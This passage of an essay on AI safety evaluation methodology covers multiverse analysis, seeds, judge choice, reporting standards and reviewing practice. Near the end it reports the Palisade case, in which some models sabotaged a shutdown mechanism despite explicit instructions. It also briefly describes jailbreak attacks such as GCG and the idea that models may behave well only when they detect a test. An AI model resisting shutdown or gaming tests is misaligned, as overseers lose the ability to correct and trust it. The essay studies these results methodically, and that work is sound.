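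Parupudi also reports that neighbouring models in the ranking are tied on the questions that both answer stably, and concludes that unstable questions create the order. But the definition of stability makes these ties almost inevitable. A model answers a question stably only if it is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Two models can therefore differ on such a question only if one always gets it right and the other always gets it wrong, which will rarely happen with models of similar ability.

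Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often configuration choices lead to false conclusions when language models label text for social scientists. They define the risk as the chance of a wrong conclusion from a randomly chosen reasonable configuration:

risk = E_φ [ 1 if θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*, otherwise 0 ]

One study tested 2,361 hypotheses with 18 models and compared the conclusion from each configuration with the conclusion from the reference labels. The best models gave the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and the smaller ones for half. Most of the errors were missed effects. When a p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70 percent.

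They also tested whether at least one configuration could produce a chosen wrong answer. By picking among the models and prompts, a researcher could find a significant effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and could reverse the direction of 68.3 percent of the real effects. A single reversing combination is therefore weak evidence against a claim. The evidence is stronger when more combinations reverse the claim, when they reverse it by more, and when they are the ones closest to its intended use.

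Prompt choice accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in whether conclusions were wrong, even though Zhang found that rewording a judge prompt moved a harmful-response rate by up to 24 points. These results are compatible if rewording often shifts the rates of both groups in a comparison equally, because the difference between the groups then stays the same.

### Can poor choices bury a true effect?

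The main objection to these methods is that a long list of weak alternatives can make a real effect look fragile. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, calculate that if an analysis includes five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only 1 of the 32 combinations (3 percent) uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4 percent. If the effect is visible only with good measurements, the median result across all combinations may show no effect.

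Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend first sorting decisions by whether their options are equivalent. If there is good reason to think they are, the analysis should include all of them. If one option is better, the others should stay out. If nobody knows, researchers can run the alternatives but should call that part exploratory. By this standard, a validated judge and a crude keyword list don't belong in the same multiverse. The company's cutoffs of 3 and 5 aren't equivalent either, because they measure different things, so their results need separate verdicts. Parupudi's lowest score for gemma4-31b raises the same issue. The model scores 88 percent under the reference configuration but 31 percent under this one, and guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so this configuration may simply be a poor way to read the model's answers.

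Political scientists have argued over the same point. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran a very large number of analyses of several well-known questions and reported that many results were unstable. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from Auspurg's department, she replied that including unjustified models overstates uncertainty and hides robust findings. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the list may assume away the uncertainty under study. They add that even in Auspurg's restricted set, over 65 percent of the estimates were not significant.

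The reply is right that a critic shouldn't be able to settle a dispute by declaring the other side's choices invalid. Its numerical point is weaker, because an estimate can be non-significant when there is too little data, even if the effect is real. Safety researchers also have an advantage here, because they can often test whether a choice is justified before putting it on the list, for example by checking two judges against human labels.

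When doubt remains, the experimenter can report the result with and without the disputed alternatives. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) fitted its statistical model to many configurations, then refitted it to only the 16 models in their standard configuration. In English, 37.5 percent of the smaller set and 36.1 percent of the full set were least safe, and the model rankings held. Reporting this check takes one sentence. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, asks how multiverse analysis can help readers who may struggle to interpret the uncertainty in even one analysis. A short statement of which choices change the conclusion will probably help them more than a graph of a thousand results.

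### What ablations leave out

Most machine-learning papers include an ablation, in which researchers rerun an experiment with one component removed or changed. An ablation usually shows which parts of a new method contribute to its success, but it seldom covers the default settings that the method and its baselines inherited.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested how much the random seed affects results in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same algorithm. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed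 had used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also changed the size of the network that controlled a simulated hopping robot. With a larger network, the score of an algorithm called PPO fell from 2,790 to 61, while the score of one version of its rival, TRPO, rose from 2,674 to 2,980. A paper that tested only the larger network would have reported that TRPO was far better. But Henderson and colleagues changed settings one at a time, and they warned that a large network may need other adjustments to work with PPO. The score of 61 may therefore reflect untuned settings rather than a weakness in the algorithm.

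Later work turned these warnings into statistical advice. *How Many Random Seeds?* uses power analysis to calculate how many runs an experiment needs to detect a difference of a given size. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half the time. They proposed using the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging, and reporting it with bootstrap intervals. With this method, several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed.

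In adversarial training, the problem was poorly tuned baselines. Earlier benchmarks had found that stopping the standard method early matched almost all the gains from newer methods. Pang and colleagues found that 21 published methods differed in learning rate, batch size, training length and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step). A small change in weight decay alone could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7 points, enough to outweigh the benefit a paper claimed for its new method. When they retrained TRADES, an older method, with better settings, it set a new record. A team that tunes its own method but takes a competitor's settings from old code may therefore be measuring the effect of tuning rather than the effect of its method.

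Ablations still tend to omit repeat runs. *Autorubric* (2026) tests several judge settings on 80 items but runs each configuration only once, so it calls the differences descriptive. Combining repeated verdicts from the same judge raised one Gemini model's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered a GPT model's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. With only one run per configuration, it is hard to tell whether the GPT model's loss is real. Papers also tend to leave out runs that fail. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which ran a preregistered multiverse of text-analysis methods, reports that one fine-tuned model failed completely in 36 cases and notes that published studies rarely document such failures. If a method works in only half of its runs, leaving out the others makes it look more reliable than it is.

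A better ablation for a safety method would vary at least one inherited setting along with the method. For example, a team could train with and without its method at both the inherited learning rate and a third of it, using four seeds for each combination, for 16 runs. Suppose the method lowers the harmful-response rate by 10 points at the inherited learning rate but by only 1 point at the lower one, where the model learns the intended task equally well. If the difference between those two effects is larger than the variation between seeds, most of the method's benefit came from protecting against a learning rate that was too high.

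## Reporting settings and reviewing other people's claims

A paper on a new safety method might give its learning rate as 0.00002. A reader can't recognise an inherited default from that number alone. The reader also needs to know where the value came from, such as an old configuration file, and whether the team tested other values.

### What to put in the report

The company that compared models A and B could report its settings as follows. Details not in the earlier example are also invented.

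| Setting | Value | Source | Other values tried | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | A and B, builds 41 and 42, 16-bit weights | company's choice | none | unknown |
| System prompt | none supplied, but the template adds the date | model's chat template | none | unknown |
| Temperature | 0 | benchmark code | 0.7, 1.0 | B still safer at cutoff 3 |
| Responses per request | 1 | benchmark code | none | rare failures not measured |
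| Token limit | 512 | benchmark code | none | 3 of 400 responses reached it |
| Judge model | exact version, temperature 0 | earlier paper | none | unknown |
| Judge prompt | prompt 1, full text attached | earlier paper | prompt 2 | both rates rise, B still safer at cutoff 3 |
| Cutoff | 3 or more counts as harmful | earlier paper | 4, 5 | at 5, A is safer if the temperature is above 0 |

A reader should look for settings that the company took from elsewhere and never varied. The token limit is one, but it probably didn't affect the results much because so few responses reached it. Using only one judge model is a more serious problem, since a different judge might have ranked the models differently.

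The company should attach the system prompt and judge prompt as files, because they won't fit in a table and small changes in their wording can change the result. It should also give the version of each software package, an identifier for the exact state of its code, and the date of each run on a hosted model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends keeping logs of both the target model and the judge, with labels that separate debugging runs from final ones. It also recommends recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the company ran one configuration or picked the best of 18.

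A report should give a range beside its headline number. At a cutoff of 3, the company could report a harmful-response rate of 10 percent for model B (10 to 17 across the temperatures and judge prompts tested) and 20 percent for model A (20 to 30). It should then disclose that at a temperature of 1.0, B gave the most severe kind of response to between 9 and 12.5 percent of requests, compared with 4 to 6 percent for A. These ranges cover only the effect of the settings, so each rate also needs a confidence interval for sampling error.

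Finally, the company should release a file with one row per response, containing the request ID, the response's text, the reason it stopped, the judge's raw score and the final label. Readers can then move the cutoff, treat refusals differently or test whether the two models differ on the same requests.

Some of this text may be dangerous to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding hazardous test questions and details of successful attacks from the public, and sharing them with trusted bodies where there is a legitimate need. The company can usually still publish the identifiers, scores and labels, which are enough to check the cutoff and would be of almost no use to an attacker.

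### What existing standards require

The general standards for machine learning cover settings only in broad terms and don't specifically mention most of those in the table. One such standard is the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, requires authors to fill in about their paper. Another is REFORMS, a list of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in their research.

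Newer documents deal with language models directly. NIST released AI 800-2, its draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices one by one and recommends stricter ones, including several runs of every task and tests with reworded instructions. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a separate NIST draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) propose a standard form for describing models and datasets. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards, a shared format for gathering results from many sources into one database. The *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment includes a checklist for studies of behaviour such as deception and resistance to shutdown.

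| Standard | What it asks about settings | What it asks about their effect |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist (2025) | hyperparameters and how authors chose them | error bars |
| REFORMS | how authors selected models and hyperparameters | estimates of uncertainty |
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | settings of the evaluation protocol | covers sensitivity analysis |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | model version, provider, code version, prompts, sampling and scoring settings | record of settings tried and discarded |
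| ISED | model version, temperature, system prompts, judge model and prompt | confidence intervals, extent of human checks |
| Amironesei and Dunietz, basic model form | optional description of the evaluation | nothing specific |
| Reuel and colleagues, Evaluation Cards | temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template, reasoning | flags different setups and diverging scores |
| *Position* (on anthropomorphic misalignment) | judge version, prompt, temperature and number of samples, plus cutoff and boundary rule | vary prompts, temperature and seeds, and report the effect |

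The *Position* checklist is the strictest. An author who followed it would have to report, for example, whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts as misaligned. The basic model form is the weakest because it requires only enough information to identify the model, so a company could comply without reporting any evaluations. Any group can write a stricter version of the form, called a profile, that makes the evaluation field compulsory for its own area.

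A standard can also leave out the experiments that need it most. The international network's guidance excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model is inclined to behave, which rules out most experiments that measure a harmful-response rate. Its advice on logs and settings applies to those experiments just as well.

Evaluation Cards address a different problem. Readers often can't tell from a reported score what was measured. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Their format links the score to a particular 500-question version of MATH, a subset of advanced questions, and the organisation that ran the test. The earlier formats they reviewed include STREAM, a standard for evaluations in the reports that companies publish with new models. None of these formats combines reporting rules, data from individual runs and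 descriptions of benchmarks in this way.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results in their database lack at least one basic setting. They observe that researchers have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, partly because it repeats work they have done for other documents.

The best experimental evidence on reporting checklists comes from animal research. Hair and colleagues (2019) reported a randomised trial at the journal PLOS ONE in which editors asked some authors to complete a checklist and put others through the usual process. No paper in either group met every checklist item, and reporting improved on only one, the description of how the animals were housed and kept.

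A stricter policy at the Nature journals seems to have done better. After the journals introduced a compulsory checklist in 2013, the share of their animal studies that reported all four basic safeguards against bias, such as blinding, rose from zero to only about one in six. Comparable papers elsewhere hardly changed. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, but both results suggest that a form has little effect unless someone checks the answers. *Position*, the paper by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues on safety evaluations, accordingly recommends that reviewers reject papers that ignore agreed practices. It also recommends separate guidelines for each subfield, because authors are less likely to take a general list seriously.

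Recording settings automatically may work better than asking authors to remember them. Evaluation software already has the temperature and token limit when it sends a request. Reuel and colleagues draw on a format with converters for several popular evaluation programs, so authors who use those programs wouldn't need to type the values again. But software can't record why someone chose a value, so authors would still have to fill in the source column.

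### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study write down their plan before they collect the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model.

Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose a favourable result afterwards. If safety training had no effect, 18 independent analyses would have a 60 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The company's 18 combinations share the same responses, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Naming one main analysis in the plan removes this problem, but doesn't show whether the result depends on a default setting. The plan should therefore also list the alternative settings to test and the result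 that would overturn the claim.

Evaluators often need trial runs before they can write a sensible plan. The network suggests splitting the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final result. That split suits large benchmarks better than small ones. With 200 requests, a final set of 20 percent has only 40. If 4 of those draw harmful responses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the harmful response rate runs from about 3 to 24 percent. The network notes that the size of each set matters more than the percentage. The company would do better to adjust its settings on 50 requests and keep 150 for the final result.

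### Should everyone use the same settings?

If every paper used the same temperature, token limit and judge, readers could compare results directly. At present, researchers often have to rerun older methods under their own setup to make a fair comparison. *Position* points out that a team saves money by testing on its own small selection of requests, but this raises costs for everyone who later wants to compare their results with the team's.

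The usual objection to shared settings is that they give every paper the same error. This error can distort comparisons because its size often varies by model and attack. *Position* applied two popular judges to about 5.3 million responses. The gap between the judges' results varied by up to 25 percent between attacks and up to 24 percent between models, even though all four models in one comparison came from the same Mistral base model.

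Suppose two attacks each succeed on 20 percent of requests, and every laboratory uses a judge that catches 90 percent of harmful responses. If the judge wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless responses to the first attack and 25 percent of those to the second, the laboratories will report success rates of 26 and 38 percent. They will all wrongly conclude that the second attack is stronger.

Shared settings can also favour models that happen to fit them. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its response with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here". A model that usually words its agreement differently is harder to push towards that phrase, so it can look more robust than it is. Developers may also train models against the shared test. The R2D2 defence trains a model to resist an attack that uses these fixed phrases. The trained model held up fairly well against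 other attacks of the same type but remained vulnerable to one that rewrites the whole request.

The international network wants every model scored the same way, but lets prompts and sampling settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This is sensible for capability tests with clear right answers. For harmful responses, however, the 5.3 million judgments show that the same scoring procedure can still treat two models differently.

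The best compromise is for each paper to report one result at the community's standard settings, for comparison with earlier work, and another at the settings that best fit its claim. If the two results differ, readers learn that the standard settings matter. *Position* similarly recommends reporting at least two popular judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. It also proposes that benchmarks include a small fixed set for quick experiments and a full set for headline claims, and that maintainers release new hidden questions regularly, perhaps every quarter.

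### The case for present habits

*Position* also gives arguments against its own recommendations. One is that larger datasets and more configurations could require so much computation that they shut out university teams, which have produced many of the field's ideas. With its usual settings, a well-known attack called GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model (computations of the next token) for a single request, so testing 100 requests under six configurations takes about 154 million.

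Small experiments can also be enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests tested, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 93 to 100 percent. A reviewer doesn't need 500 more requests to believe that the attack works on requests of that kind. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a small improvement from a defence, or to a comparison between two attacks that succeed 60 and 70 percent of the time.

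Another argument is that imperfect judges are the only practical way to label so many responses, and that they are improving. That is a good reason to keep using them, but their improvement is also a reason to name the exact version used, since results from an old judge may not match those from a new one.

*Position* also raises the possibility that researchers should not focus on testing a model's responses, because a capable model might behave well only when it detects a test. They could study the model's internal workings instead, but those methods have settings too. According to the *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment, some detectors of deception read the model's activations at only the last token of a response, while others average over the whole response, which can dilute the signal from a brief lie. In that paper's tests, two such detectors often raised false alarms on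 honest material, including obvious sarcasm and translations of someone else's lie.

The broadest argument is that machine learning has progressed rapidly with flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved greatly while researchers were criticising the standard score for disagreeing with human judgment. This is persuasive about the field as a whole, since many teams try many methods and the useful ones tend to survive, but it is much less reassuring about any single claim. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for errors to average out over hundreds of papers.

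Limited resources are a good reason to check fewer settings, but not to leave any out of the report, since the settings table takes perhaps an hour to complete.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer rarely has time to examine every setting, so it makes sense to start with the one that would most directly change the conclusion if it had another reasonable value.

| Claim | Nearest setting | Check with released data | Decisive rerun |
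|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses these requests | temperature, number of samples | how often repeated responses differ | more samples at the product's temperature |
| Model B is safer than model A | judge, cutoff | both rates at every cutoff | a second judge on the same responses |
| The model can't do this task | token budget | tokens used in each success and failure | failed tasks with a larger budget |
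| The safeguard survives fine-tuning | learning rate, seed | spread across the seeds reported | five new seeds with shuffled data |
| The model resists shutdown | wording of the instructions | what the model read before it acted | the same task with clearer instructions |

Next, the reviewer should ask where the value came from. If the paper cites earlier work, the reviewer should check whether that work tested the value, since three papers in a row may have used the same cutoff without comparing it with another. If someone did test it, the reviewer should check that the test used a similar model, judge and type of request.

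The reviewer can then recompute the result from the released data, but reading the data matters just as much. The *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment examined DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour whose creators reported 97.1 percent agreement with human labels, and found that the prompts in 18 percent of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone. Researchers at Princeton University describe a similar problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, nearly every agent's estimates of its own success looked more accurate.

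Reviewers can also quickly check that the abstract matches the main text. *Evaluation Cards* reports 10 interviews and 101,843 results in its abstract, but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in its introduction. The difference doesn't affect the findings, but a similar mismatch in a harmful-response rate might.

If doubt remains, the reviewer should request one decisive rerun rather than many extra experiments, and state in advance what each outcome would mean. For the company's claim, a reviewer could ask the company to rerun the same 200 requests on both models at a temperature of 1.0, the chatbot's setting, and count the responses that score 5 separately. If model B gives more responses that score 5 than model A, the abstract has to mention it. The rerun takes 400 new responses and 400 judge calls. If the company can't do the rerun, it can limit its claim to a temperature of 0.

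Independent reruns are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases.

One objection to strict reviewing is that demands for more evidence can delay action on a real danger, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. The *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment argues that a behaviour seen under one set of conditions can already justify monitoring, outside testing or incident reports, but that researchers shouldn't describe it as proof of what the model intends. A reviewer can therefore ask for a more modest conclusion without delaying action. Claims that a model is safe deserve at least as much scrutiny, because a mistaken one removes a reason for caution.

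### A correction and how far it travelled

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models working through a series of simple tasks sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Some did so even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. The press presented this as a sign that AI systems were trying to preserve themselves.

The wording of the prompt is the setting most relevant to that claim. The prompt gave the model tasks to finish and told it to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, but did not make clear which instruction took priority. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the scenario with a prompt that gave priority to allowing the shutdown, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that much of the behaviour came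 from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

The Palisade team later ran a much larger experiment, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. How clearly the instruction was worded made a large difference. Its position did too, and surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message. But some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, in up to 97 percent of trials under one configuration. The correction therefore meant that self-preservation was no longer the obvious explanation, but it didn't show that clear instructions always prevent interference.

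The correction reached other researchers. The 2026 version of the Palisade paper is titled *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, which names the unfinished task as the cause. The *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment, which appeared at a major conference in 2026, uses the case as an example of a missing control experiment, though its introduction also cites the Palisade study in a list of "human-like" failures. It is much harder to find out how many readers of the original news stories heard about the ambiguous prompt.

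Evidence from medicine suggests that many readers miss corrections. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted article after its retraction, and found that only about 5 percent acknowledged it. A retraction is more formal than a follow-up post on a forum, so corrections posted on forums may spread even less.

Corrections probably reach more people when the original authors change the source that others use. When METR removed the penalty from its curve, organisations that take figures directly from METR could pick up the new estimates without reading about the mistake. The team behind TAR released a second version of its model after finding contaminated data, but anyone who had already downloaded the first version still had the faulty model. A reviewer who finds an error should therefore ask the authors to correct the paper, code and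 published data together, with a new version number and a note giving the old and new results.
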